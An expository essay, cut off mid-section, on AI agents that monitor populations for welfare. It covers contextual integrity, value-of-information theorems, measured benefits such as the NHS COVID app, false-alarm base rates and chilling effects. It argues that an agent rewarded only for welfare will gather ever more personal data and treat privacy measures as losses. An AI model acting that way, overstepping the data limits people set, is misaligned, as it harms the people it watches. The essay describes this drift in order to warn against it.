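# AI agents that monitor populations to help them: privacy, training and tests for surveillance creep

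## Agents that watch people in order to help them

Governments, charities and companies collect information about large numbers of people to find those who need help. Public health agencies gather reports from clinics and laboratories to catch disease outbreaks early. Aid programmes use household data to estimate which families are poorest, and send them money. AI companies scan conversations with their chatbots for signs that a user may be thinking of suicide. A *monitoring agent* is an AI system that takes over this kind of work. It gathers data about many people, chooses actions meant to help them, and can affect what it observes next.

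An agent that monitors a population to find people who are sick must also watch people who are healthy. Most of the people it watches will never need its help, but they still give up some privacy. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the data improve the help and how much harm the monitoring does. That judgment holds only as long as the agent stays within the limits people have set for it.

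### How an agent differs from a camera or a database

An ordinary camera makes a recording that someone may or may not watch. Anna Gielas, writing for the Institute of Current World Affairs (ICWA), describes newer systems that use footage of one place to build a statistical model of what usually happens there, then send an alert when something rare appears. In Baltimore, police with guns drawn ordered a teenager to the ground outside his high school because surveillance software had misidentified his snack as a gun. Recording him would not have harmed anyone, but the software also interpreted the footage, and police acted on its mistake.

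Even that software analyzes only what somebody has pointed the camera at. A monitoring agent chooses what to observe next, and its actions affect the data it collects. If it sends a nurse to one street, it learns a lot about that street and nothing about the next one, which may then look healthy only because nobody has visited.

A database also differs in that a row does nothing until somebody queries it. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey AI agents that keep information from one task to the next, and stress that a stored record can shape or even authorise a later action. Some records are triggers, which determine when the agent acts without being asked. Others keep their influence after they are out of date. For example, a summary from months ago may override newer evidence because the agent's search ranks it higher. A note from June that a resident is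 away for the summer could mean that nobody visits her in August, even if she has returned.

The agent also infers things that nobody told it. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an early case from the United States, in which officials compared a list of welfare recipients with a list of federal employees and found people who were on both. Neither list alone showed that these people were claiming welfare while on the government payroll. An agent with many sources can make such inferences continuously.

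### A town in a heat wave

In an invented example, a town has 10,000 residents over 75, and a heat wave has put 100 of them in danger. The town can make 500 home visits a day, so visiting everyone would take twenty days, which is far too slow. These residents live in ten districts of 1,000 each. The two hot districts each have 30 residents in danger, and the other eight each have 5. A monitoring agent decides where the 500 visits go.

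The agent could draw on three sources. Clinics could send the number of heat cases in each district, without names. The electricity company could send readings for each household, from which the agent might infer that a fan is off on the hottest afternoon of the year, or that nobody has boiled a kettle since yesterday. Microphones in the home could pick up a fall or confused speech, but they would also pick up all phone calls and quarrels, and the voices of visitors who had never heard of the scheme.

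Most people will feel that some of these sources intrude more than others, and that the difference isn't only a matter of quantity. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the most widely used explanation of why.

### Contextual integrity

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposed that people have privacy when information about them moves according to the norms of the setting it came from. In the first version of the theory, norms of distribution govern where information may go, and norms of appropriateness govern what people may reveal or ask. For example, in a doctor's surgery it is appropriate for a patient to talk about her physical condition but not her salary (Zimmer, 2005, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*).

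By 2019 Nissenbaum was describing every *information flow* with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the data subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information flows). A description that omits any of these is ambiguous.

Suppose a doctor finds that a woman has a weak heart and tells the nurse who will give her medicine. The doctor is the sender, the nurse is the recipient, the patient is the data subject, and the diagnosis is the type of information. The transmission principle is that the diagnosis is shared in confidence and for her treatment. If the doctor tells the woman's employer, the sender, subject and diagnosis stay the same, but the recipient changes, and so does the transmission principle, because the employer isn't treating her. Unlike telling the nurse, telling the employer breaks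 the norms of medicine.

A dispassionate defense of that verdict would have to weigh the harm to the patient, who might lose her job, against the employer's interests. Nissenbaum adds that the leak also damages medicine by undermining its purpose. Patients who fear that their diagnoses will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, move from one doctor to another, or stay away altogether, which endangers their own health and other people's. The same argument may also support passing the patient's data to public health officials who are tracing a contagious disease, even against her wishes.

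Under this theory, a town can't defend a street camera by saying that anyone could see the street anyway. As Nissenbaum observes, a passer-by who sees you can also be seen by you, and a camera removes that reciprocity. But opponents of monitoring can't object to data collection alone, because the theory defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, not as data minimisation (collecting and keeping no more personal data than the stated purpose needs).

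In the heat-wave town, households let the electricity company have their meter readings so that it can bill them. Sending the readings to a welfare agent changes who receives them and the condition under which they are shared. Nissenbaum gives existing norms the benefit of the doubt, so these changes count against the new flow from the start. It can still be justified if it does better than the old one by the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Nissenbaum concedes to her critics that a norm may have become established because it suits the powerful.

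Two gaps in the theory matter more for monitoring agents. The first is that it has no parameter for *use*. The town is the same recipient whether it uses a reading to find a resident without a fan or to find a lodger she hasn't declared. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add such a parameter, and by 2019 she was leaning towards it. The second gap concerns raw signals, such as mouse clicks or a motion detector's output. These appear to mean nothing until somebody analyses them, so norms about *types* of information don't apply to them. A stream of meter pulses is close to being a raw signal of this kind.

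### Why an agent with welfare as its only goal takes all the data it can get

None of these norms appears in the usual mathematical statement of what it is to help a population. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, write the goal as

$$\text{welfare}(\pi; w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,w(x)\,u(x,y;\pi)\,\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy that determines who receives what, $x$ is the information the system has about a person, $y$ is the fact it predicts, $u$ is how much the person benefits under the policy, and $w$ is the weight the planner gives that person. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the population. Their main point is that welfare is a better target than accuracy. The invented town illustrates this, since an agent that predicted "not in danger" for all 10,000 residents would be right 99% of the time and help no one.

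A designer could count the loss of privacy as part of $u$. But if $u$ covers only the benefit of the help, the formula gives the agent no reason to leave any data alone. The statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem to this effect in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), though Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage. The theorem is as follows.

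An agent must choose one act $a$ from a menu. The value of the act, $u(a,h)$, depends on which hypothesis $h$ about the world is true, and the agent gives each hypothesis a probability $P(h)$. If it chooses at once, the best it can expect is

$$V_0=\max_a \sum_h P(h)\,u(a,h).$$

Call the act that achieves this $a^*$. Alternatively, the agent can first make a free observation, which will have one of several outcomes $e$, and choose afterwards. It will then take the best act for whichever outcome turns up, so before looking it can expect

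$$V_1=\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \sum_h P(h\mid e)\,u(a,h).$$

The claim is that $V_1 \geq V_0$.

1. Imagine that the agent looks, ignores what it sees, and does $a^*$ anyway. It can expect exactly $V_0$, as if it had never looked. This is because its probabilities after each outcome, weighted by how likely the outcome is, average back to the probabilities it started with: $\sum_e P(e)P(h\mid e)=P(h)$.
2. Whatever the outcome, $a^*$ is still on the menu. So the best act given that outcome is at least as good as $a^*$ given that outcome.
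3. Since this holds for each outcome, it holds for the average over outcomes. The average for the best acts is $V_1$ and the average for $a^*$ is $V_0$.

Looking is strictly better unless some single act is best whatever the outcome, in which case the two values are equal. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to taxes. A country that can set a different tax regime in each state does at least as well as one with a single national regime, since it could always choose the national regime for every state.

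Suppose the agent in the invented town has one visit left and must send it to one of two districts. It knows that only one is hot, but not which. A visit to a randomly chosen resident has a 3% chance of finding someone in danger in the hot district (30 in 1,000) and a 0.5% chance in the other (5 in 1,000). If the agent picks a district at random, the chance is 1.75%. If the clinic counts identify the hot district, the agent can send the visit there, and the chance is 3%.

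In Good's analysis, consulting a record one already holds counts as an observation like any other. This considerably widens what a monitoring agent can observe, because a town holds many records, such as those on housing, library loans and parking fines, and the agent can check each one without collecting new data. *Surveillance creep*, the gradual growth of monitoring beyond what people first approved, can start without any bad motive.

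David Blackwell's theorem is about choosing between two sources of data. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) calls source A more informative than source B if, in every decision problem, any expected losses attainable with B are also attainable with A. He proved that this holds whenever someone with A's result could simulate B's result by adding noise, without knowing the truth. That person could follow the best plan for B using the simulated result and do equally well, so the best plan with A can't be worse. In 1951 Blackwell could prove the converse only for two possible states of the world. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, cite his 1953 paper for the full equivalence with any finite number of states.

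The simplest case in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) is that seeing X and Y together is more informative than seeing X alone. Adding home audio to electricity readings therefore can't lower the value of the best plan, but replacing the readings with audio might. Blackwell's ordering is only partial, as *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, so some pairs of sources can't be ranked. Audio and electricity readings are probably such a pair, since adding noise to one won't produce the other. The theorem therefore gives an agent a reason to add sources rather than choose among them.

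Privacy measures blur the original data by, for example, replacing household records with district totals, deleting old records, or adding random noise. *Differential privacy* uses such noise to guarantee that a published result would be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data were included. By Blackwell's result, none of these measures can raise the welfare that an ideal decision maker can expect to produce, so an agent whose only goal is welfare will count them as a loss or, at best, as harmless.

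### Where the proof breaks down

According to Ahmed and Salow, Good had to assume that looking takes no money or time and forgoes no opportunity, that it doesn't affect any event on which the success of the acts depends, and that the agent revises its probabilities correctly and then picks the act with the highest expected value. A real agent that watches people can violate all of these assumptions.

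To begin with the agent's competence, suppose that clinics in the invented town's hot district are so busy that they file their reports late, which makes their counts look low. An agent with the fixed rule "visit the district with the higher count" now goes to the wrong district every time. Its chance of finding someone in danger drops from 1.75% without the data to 0.5% with them. The counts are still perfectly informative, and an agent that knew about the delay would visit the district with the lower count. Step 2 of the proof fails because the agent no longer takes the best act for each outcome.

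Iqbal and Rainforth work out when this can happen, for data that one party collects and another acts on by its own rule, such as a regulator who applies a fixed test to a drug trial. The expected loss has two parts: the loss under the best use of the data, and an excess that comes from the rule. More data can reduce the first part but increase the excess. For rules that depend only on what a correct reasoner would believe after seeing the data, they prove that more information never raises the expected loss if and only if that loss is a concave function of the belief. This means that the loss at an uncertain belief must be at least as large as the average loss at the more certain beliefs that the data could lead to. The late-report rule fails this test because it does worse when the evidence is conclusive than when there is none. The result matters for towns, where the agent may collect the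 data while a visiting team follows a protocol that nobody has revised to take account of it.

Ahmed and Salow give a stranger example, in which the agent reasons faultlessly and still loses. A clock with no markings has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. A glance tells you the direction to within one step. If the hand is at 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you become two-thirds confident that the number is even and pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is. You lose, because 53 is odd. If the number is even, you bet on odd and lose in the same way, so you could have foreseen the loss before you looked. The example depends on a disputed view of perception, on which you can receive evidence without knowing exactly what evidence you received. Software that gets a meter reading as a number knows which number it got, so the clock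 is probably a smaller worry for a monitoring agent than late reports are. Ahmed and Salow still draw useful advice from the example, which is to make your act depend on the answer to a question and to look only as a way of doing that. A monitoring agent would go against this advice if it collected audio from the home of a resident who is already on today's visit list and will stay on it whatever the microphone picks up.

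People's reactions undermine step 1. Its averaging works only if the probabilities are the same whether or not the agent looks, and people who know they are being watched may behave differently. Rosenfeld and Xu imagine a school that uses a predictive model to pick pupils for extra help with an exam. Some of the pupils it picks don't take part, and others try to appear suitable. Nissenbaum's patients, who avoid the doctor for fear of a leak, are a worse case because they get sicker as well as becoming harder to monitor. If residents of the invented town heard that visiting the clinic put them on a list, some would stay at home during the heat. The counts would fall while the danger rose, and better analysis of the remaining data could not fully make up for the missing visits.

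An observation that costs $c$, measured on the same scale as the benefits, is worth making only when $V_1 - V_0 > c$. For the last visit in the invented town, the clinic counts are worth 1.25 percentage points, so collecting them is justified only if it costs less than that. The philosopher Wheeler describes it as Bayesian lore that all supposed exceptions to Good's principle are hidden costs of this sort, and that making the cost explicit leaves an ordinary trade-off.

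That is a fair reply for someone deciding on her own behalf. A monitoring agent, however, weighs only the drawbacks that its designers wrote into its reward, and other people bear the harms left out. The reward may well include the electricity company's fee for the readings, but it won't include the discomfort of a woman who no longer speaks freely on the telephone in her own kitchen unless somebody finds a way to estimate it and add it. Until then, the agent will keep treating listening in her kitchen as harmless.

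## Measuring what monitoring gains

The value of a data source is the difference between how people fare when the agent has it and when the agent doesn't. For the last visit in the invented town, the value of the clinic counts was 1.25 percentage points. Repeating the comparison for each source across all 500 visits gives the town a first estimate of what it would gain by watching its residents more closely.

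### Adding one source at a time

With no data, the agent picks 500 of the 10,000 residents at random and finds 5 of the 100 who are in danger. With the clinic counts, it sends all 500 visits to the two hot districts, where 3% of residents are in danger, and finds 15.

Now suppose that the electricity reading flags 70% of the people in danger and 5% of everyone else. If the agent has readings for the two hot districts only, it flags 42 of the 60 residents in danger there and 97 of the 1,940 who are fine. It visits those 139 homes first. It then makes its other 361 visits at random among the 1,861 unflagged homes in the same districts, where 18 people in danger remain, and finds $361 \times 18/1861 \approx 3.5$ of them, for a total of 45.5.

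With readings for the whole town, the agent gets another 426 flags from the eight cooler districts, of which 28 are correct. It still visits the hot-district flags first, so it has 361 visits left for these 426 homes and finds $361 \times 28/426 \approx 23.7$ more people, for a total of 65.7. Now suppose the agent also has audio from every home, and its flags catch 80% of the people in danger and only 4% of the rest. That makes 476 flags, which the agent has enough visits to cover, so it finds about 80 people.

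| What the agent has (invented figures) | Homes monitored | People in danger found | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5 | – |
| Clinic counts by district | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Counts, and readings in the two hot districts | 2,000 | 45.5 | 30.5 |
| Counts, and readings for everyone | 10,000 | 65.7 | 20.2 |
| Counts, readings and audio for everyone | 10,000 | about 80 | about 14 |

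Good's theorem implies that an ideal agent never does worse as it moves down this table, but it doesn't specify the size of the gains, which shrink quickly here. With readings from the first 2,000 homes, the agent finds about 15 more people per 1,000 homes monitored. It finds about 2.5 more per 1,000 with readings from the other 8,000, and about 1.4 more per 1,000 with microphones in all 10,000.

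An engineer with a finished system would probably measure each source in the opposite direction, by removing it and seeing how much worse the results become. This is an *ablation test*, and it can mislead when sources overlap. With clinic counts alone, the agent finds 10 extra people. If it also has readings for everyone and treats all flags alike, removing the counts lowers the total only from 65.7 to about 62. Once it has audio as well, it can visit every flagged home without knowing which districts are hot, so removing the counts barely changes the total. A town that tested only the finished system might conclude that the clinic counts were useless, drop its least intrusive source and keep the microphones. It is safer to start with the least intrusive source and measure what each addition contributes.

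The town would also have to find out how often its flags are wrong. The 361 random visits in the third row find only 3.5 people, but they would let the town find out whether the readings miss anyone. When the agent has readings for everyone, all 500 visits go to flagged homes and nobody checks the rest. The flags would then look better than they are, because the town would learn about people the flags missed only from a hospital or a coroner.

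### Finding people is not the same as helping them

The table counts people found, but accurate prediction improves lives only if effective help follows. A visitor who finds a confused woman in a hot flat does her little good without water, a fan or a way to move her somewhere cooler. Wisconsin's public schools are a well-studied case in which the effectiveness of the help is in doubt.

From 2012 to 2023 Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil and their school to estimate the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the system's scores with what happened to about 215,000 pupils. The predictions were good. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, against fewer than 70% of those labelled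 high-risk. When one pupil graduated on time and another didn't, the first had the higher score about 80% of the time.

The system labelled pupils high-risk if their continuous score fell on one side of a fixed cutoff. To find out whether the labels helped anyone, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and just below the cutoff. These pupils are nearly identical, except that those with the label should get priority for tutoring or counselling, so any jump in graduation rates at the cutoff is probably due to the label. The estimated jump was 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12.

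The system may still have helped, because the interval also includes some very large benefits. Even a 5-point gain is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The estimate comes from 1,888 pupils near the cutoff, so it can't show what the label did for those at much higher risk. The study does show that nearly a decade of accurate predictions didn't produce a benefit large enough to measure reliably.

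One possible explanation is that schools didn't know what to do with the scores. The state advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it gave them no prescriptive guidelines for acting on a score, and nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received. Without those records, it is hard to tell whether the help failed or never came. A town that carefully records its residents' electricity use should be just as careful to record what its visitors do when they arrive.

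Even a successful programme may reward the wrong thing. For example, the model in Rosenfeld and Xu's imagined school doesn't account for how much each pupil would benefit from passing the exam.

### Measuring health directly

Researchers have come closer to measuring the final benefit for contact tracing. The NHS COVID-19 app, which launched in England and Wales in September 2020, used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other. If a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, the app told recent contacts to quarantine. About 16.5 million people used it regularly. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) used two quite different methods to estimate how many infections the app prevented by the end of 2020.

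Their model started with the 1.7 million notifications that the app sent. About 6% of the people notified later tested positive. The model combined this rate with the timing of the notifications and an estimate of how much quarantine reduces transmission. That estimate was partly a guess, because one set of surveys found that only 11% of people in quarantine followed the rules properly, while others found adherence above 80%. Using a value in between, the model estimated that the app averted 284,000 cases, with a range from 108,000 to 450,000.

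The other method compared neighbouring local authorities in which different shares of people used the app. But the app was more popular in rural and richer areas, and its uptake was associated with case numbers from before its launch. Wymant and colleagues therefore compared only neighbours that had had similar case numbers before the launch, which removed this association. They estimated that the app averted 594,000 cases, with a confidence interval from 317,000 to 914,000. About 1.9 million cases were recorded in the period.

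They thought the truth probably lay between the two estimates. The comparison of neighbours overestimates the app's effect if app users were also more careful in ways that nobody measured. But the model counts only what happens after a notification, so it underestimates the effect if people kept their distance because they knew the app was running. In this case, the effect of monitoring on behaviour may be a benefit.

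A change to the app's settings in October 2020 accidentally provided some further evidence. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the app then sent 2.9 times as many notifications per case because of the change, and that its estimated effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. The rise in the modelled estimate is almost automatic, because the model multiplies by the number of notifications. The rise in the comparison of neighbouring areas is more persuasive, although a national lockdown in the same period makes it harder to interpret.

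Kendall and colleagues estimate that the app averted about 1 million cases and 9,600 deaths (range 4,600 to 13,000) over its whole first year. These are large benefits for an app that gives the authorities fairly little information about anyone. That privacy also made the benefits harder to measure, because the researchers had only anonymous, aggregated data. The benefits also depended on people's willingness to take part. After a wave of notifications in the summer of 2021, the number of phones with contact tracing switched on fell from 13.9 million to 10.6 million in about three months.

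A similar tool can achieve much less elsewhere. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* estimates that Canada's app averted at most 10,894 infections and 101 deaths between March and July 2021 in the six provinces that used it most. The populations and periods differ too much for a direct comparison, but a town that buys an English app shouldn't assume it will get the same results as England.

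### When data about groups are enough

The clinic counts in the invented town contain no names. There is some evidence that counts like these are often enough, and if they usually are, most of the case for watching individuals disappears. In Wisconsin, Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as their size and funding. They then looked at the 11% of pupils each model rated most at risk of not graduating on time. Of the pupils picked using individual data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked using school and district data. The second group needed help slightly less, but the researchers thought graduation was uncertain enough in both groups that a programme able to raise the graduation rate by 5 percentage points would do so in either. This assumes that the help works equally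 well in both groups, which they could not test directly.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, work out when this should happen. In their model, people belong to units such as schools or neighbourhoods, and each person's welfare is between 0 and 1. Help costs $c$ per person and raises welfare by $\delta$, up to a maximum of 1, so some or all of it is wasted on anyone whose welfare is already above $1-\delta$. An individual plan uses part of the budget for predictions and the rest to help the people who are worst off. A group plan uses no predictions and helps everybody in the worst-off units.

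Let $\bar\rho$ be the share of the whole population who are already well off in this sense, and let $g$ measure how far the units differ from one another, from 0 (all alike) to 1. If the units are evenly spread and the budget $B$ is some fraction of $C$, the cost of helping everyone, the value of the group plan is at least

$$B\,\frac{\delta}{c}\,\Big(1-\bar\rho + g\,\bar\rho\,(1-B/C)\Big).$$

The factor $B\delta/c$ is the most the budget could achieve with no waste. The bracket is the fraction of this that the group plan is sure to achieve. Choosing units at random would secure $1-\bar\rho$, and choosing the worst-off units adds the rest. That choice adds more when units are more unequal, and less when the budget is large enough to reach the better-off units too.

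Suppose that half the population is well off, the budget could help a tenth of all people, and predictions would use up 20% of the budget. The individual plan can then achieve at most 80% of the maximum. If the units are as unequal as possible ($g=1$), the group plan does better, achieving at least 95%. If they are nearly alike ($g=0.2$), the group plan is guaranteed to achieve only 59%, and the predictions may be worth buying.

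Shirali and colleagues found the same pattern in census data on pupils' household incomes. The group plan did better across eight very unequal school districts around Los Angeles, while the individual plan did better in Utah, where districts are more alike. They assumed that school officials could recognise the best-off 30% of their pupils and leave them out, so the group plan relied on some local knowledge of individuals, though a head teacher would have this knowledge anyway.

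A planner can also spend money on helping more people instead of improving predictions. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two using a *prediction-access ratio*, the gain from helping slightly more people divided by the gain from predicting slightly better. In the simplest model the ratio is $\gamma/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of people the programme can help and $\gamma^2$ is the fraction of the variation in benefit that the predictions explain. If a programme can reach 5% of people and its predictions explain 1% of the variation, then $\gamma=0.1$ and the ratio is 2. Expanding the programme is then the better investment unless it costs more than twice as much as improving the predictions. For programmes that try to identify the worst-off, *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) likewise finds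 that screening more people beats predicting better, except when the predictions explain none or almost all of the variation.

### Why the invented town is different

In the invented town, however, electricity readings triple the number of people found. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the town doesn't meet the conditions under which helping groups, or providing more help, works best.

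Perdomo's result holds only when more people would benefit from help than the programme can reach. The town can visit 5% of its older residents each day, but only 1% are in danger, so most extra visits would go to people who are fine. Using clinic counts alone, the town would need about 1,500 visits a day instead of 500 to find 45.5 people in danger.

The districts are also almost equal by the measure Shirali and colleagues use, which is the share of people who are well off. Danger is six times as common in the hot districts as in the others, but 97% of residents there are fine, compared with 99.5% elsewhere. Even the best group plan therefore sends 97 of every 100 visits to people who are not in danger. Among flagged homes in the hot districts, 30% contain someone in danger, so 50 visits to them would find as many people as 500 visits without the readings.

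The gain from monitoring individuals depends mainly on how common the need is. Giving money to every family in a district wastes little if most of them are poor, but if only one resident in a hundred is in danger, giving everyone the same help wastes nearly all of it. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) reaches a compatible result in a model that also adds noise to protect recipients' privacy. In that model, group plans do better when average welfare is low, budgets are small, data are expensive, inequality is high and individual welfare is hard to predict.

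A plan that visits only the town's hot districts will miss the 40 of the 100 residents in danger who live in its eight cooler districts, however many visits it makes. Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge the same drawback in Wisconsin, where ranking pupils by school pushes a struggling pupil at a good school down the list. For about 10% of the pupils in their test, the individual model predicted a less than 90% chance of graduating, but school and district data didn't indicate high risk. The researchers argue that better-resourced schools are more likely to have staff with time for such pupils, but a resident who lives alone in a cooler district may have no similar support.

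In a real case from Togo, individual data did help. During the pandemic, the government wanted to send cash to the poorest people in the 100 poorest cantons (the country's smallest administrative units), but had enough money for only 29% of the people there. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, surveyed a sample of phone subscribers, trained a model to predict poverty from how people used their phones, and applied it to the other subscribers. They then used survey data to compare this method with other ways of choosing recipients.

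| Way of choosing recipients | Share of the poorest 29% missed, in the 100 poorest cantons | Share missed, in a simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 70% | 71% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Phone data | 53% | 50% |

The phone data had a clear advantage within the poorest cantons, but nationally they were barely better than choosing by canton. This fits the theory, since places differ more across a whole country than across its poorest cantons. Nationally, a rule of paying agricultural workers did slightly better than the phone data, and it didn't require examining anyone's calls.

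Targeting by phone data also lost nearly all of its accuracy advantage over geographic targeting when the model or the data were about 18 months out of date. The researchers simulated the welfare gains using a standard formula for how much people benefit from money, and didn't observe whether recipients ate better. Many poor people also missed out for reasons unrelated to the model. Only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded. If these losses were independent of the model's errors, targeting by phone data would get money to 13 or 14 of every 100 of the poorest people, compared with about 11 for targeting by prefecture. Helping people to register might have achieved more than either targeting method.

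### Rare dangers

Some dangers aren't concentrated in particular places. An AI company that scans chatbot conversations for users at risk of suicide can't send help to a high-risk district, because those users could be anywhere. It has to find them one at a time, which raises a problem common to all searches for something rare.

Suppose, for illustration, that 0.15% of a chatbot's users are at risk in a given week. The company's detector catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm for 1% of everyone else. Out of a million users, 1,500 are at risk and the detector catches 1,350. But 998,500 are not at risk, and 1% of them is 9,985. The company therefore receives 11,335 alarms, of which

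$$\frac{1350}{1350+9985}\approx 12\%$$

are true. A detector that sounds at least 90% accurate is wrong about seven of every eight people it flags. For half of its alarms to be true, it would have to reduce its false alarms from 1% of unaffected users to about 0.14%. The same detector in a school of 1,000 pupils would raise about ten false alarms for each one or two pupils at risk.

Whether 12% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Only 6% of the people the NHS app notified tested positive, yet the app still seems to have prevented hundreds of thousands of infections. If an alarm makes the chatbot show a helpline number, nearly everyone who doesn't need it can ignore it. False alarms do far more harm if they send police to someone's door.

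A company can improve these odds by having a person read each flagged conversation before taking any other action. If this reviewer also caught 90% of true cases and wrongly confirmed 1% of the others, and made mistakes unrelated to the detector's, about 92% of the confirmed alarms would be true. The share of at-risk users correctly identified would fall from 90% to 81%. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice because the same text, such as a novelist's dialogue about a suicide, may mislead both the detector and the reviewer. Reviewers would also read the private conversations of nearly 10,000 people who were never at risk.

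When few people are at risk, it is hard even to estimate how many there are. In this example the detector flags 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true share. A company that knows its detector's error rates can correct for this. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of users flagged, then divides the result by the difference between the detection and false-alarm rates. But the estimate is very sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 0.9% and the company believed it was 1%, it would estimate that about 0.04% of users were at risk, roughly a quarter of the real number.

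None of these figures measures how many lives the detector saves. To measure that, the company would have to know what happened to people after they closed the chat, and what would have happened if it had done nothing. It can't ethically withhold all help from half of the users it believes are suicidal, but it could randomly vary the kind of help it offers, or compare users just above and just below the alarm threshold, as Perdomo and colleagues did with pupils. Either method would require more monitoring, because the company would have to follow up vulnerable people outside the chatbot.

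## Measuring the harm monitoring does

The invented town can count the people its agent finds, but it has no single measure of the harm the monitoring does to everyone else. Some of that harm falls on people who were never in the data, and some appears only years later.

| Harm | How researchers can measure it | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks and misuse of data | Count the records disclosed, then trace what anyone did with them | Mainly the people in the records |
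| False alarms | Multiply the number of wrong alarms by the harm each response does | People who resemble the target, and anyone with them |
| Self-censorship | Look for falls in lawful reading, speech or meetings | People with unpopular interests, and those who would have learned from them |
| Avoidance of services | Look for falls in enrolment or visits among people who still qualify | People who need the service, and their families |
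| Loss of trust | Compare surveys from places with more and less monitoring | Whole communities |
| Power of the data holder | List what the holder can do without permission or challenge | Critics, opponents and anyone who depends on the holder |

One of these harms can also cause another. If a leak frightens people away from a clinic, a planner who adds the harm from the leak to the harm from the missed appointments may count the same damage twice.

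### Leaks, misuse and false alarms

The number of leaked records is easy to count but is a poor measure of harm. Most leaked records probably lead to nothing, but a single record can do serious damage if somebody acts on it. In January 2026 an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) created records on eight people who had observed immigration arrests in Maine. According to Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, the government says the agent believed they were potential threats to law enforcement. The government has acknowledged that the record on one of them, Carlyn Williams, led to a stop at the Canadian border two months later. A count of leaks would miss this case because the record never left the government. To measure misuse, an auditor would have to trace records to the decisions they influenced, and usually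 only the data holder can do that.

As with the chatbot's alarms, the harm from false alarms depends on the response. When the agent in the invented town has electricity readings for everyone, about 434 of its 500 daily visits go to people who are fine, compared with 495 if it visited at random. A nurse's visit takes only a few minutes of each person's time. If armed police responded instead, as they did in Baltimore, any of the 434 mistaken visits could get someone killed.

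### What people stop reading

Self-censorship is harder to detect because it consists of things people didn't do. In 1978 the legal scholar Frederick Schauer admitted that the behavioural assumptions behind "chilling effects" were probably unprovable. In 2013 the US Supreme Court called such fears too speculative when it dismissed a challenge to government surveillance. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) recounts this history and tries to supply the missing evidence.

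In June 2013, leaks by the former contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was monitoring internet use on a large scale. Penney examined monthly views of Wikipedia articles on 48 topics related to terrorism, before and after the news. He used an *interrupted time series*, which in its usual form fits the equation

$$y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1 t+\beta_2 D_t+\beta_3 D_t\,(t-t_0)+\varepsilon_t.$$

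Here $y_t$ is the number of views in month $t$, $t_0$ is the month of the disclosures, and $D_t$ is 0 before that month and 1 from that month on. $\beta_1$ is the earlier trend, $\beta_2$ is the sudden change, $\beta_3$ is the change in the trend, and $\varepsilon_t$ is what the equation leaves unexplained. Penney found a sudden drop and a lasting change in the trend. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary by the research group where he was a fellow, reports a drop of nearly 30%. Views fell more for topics that survey respondents rated as especially sensitive.

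The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued if Snowden had leaked nothing. This is a strong assumption for articles about terrorism, because their readership rises and falls with the news. The Boston Marathon bombing happened in April 2013, and if it drew readers to these articles, part of the later fall may be fading interest. Penney considers how wars and other dramatic events affect the results, but no adjustment can rule out the influence of every such event. The larger fall for sensitive topics is better evidence of fear, although those topics may also have been the most in the news.

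View counts also don't identify readers. A drop of 30% could mean that a few people stopped reading or that many people read slightly less, and some of them may have found the same information elsewhere. The study makes it likely that news of surveillance deterred some lawful reading, but it doesn't show how much less people learned as a result.

### Patients who stay away

Nissenbaum argued that patients who fear their information will leak will avoid their doctors. Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is now a very large test of that claim.

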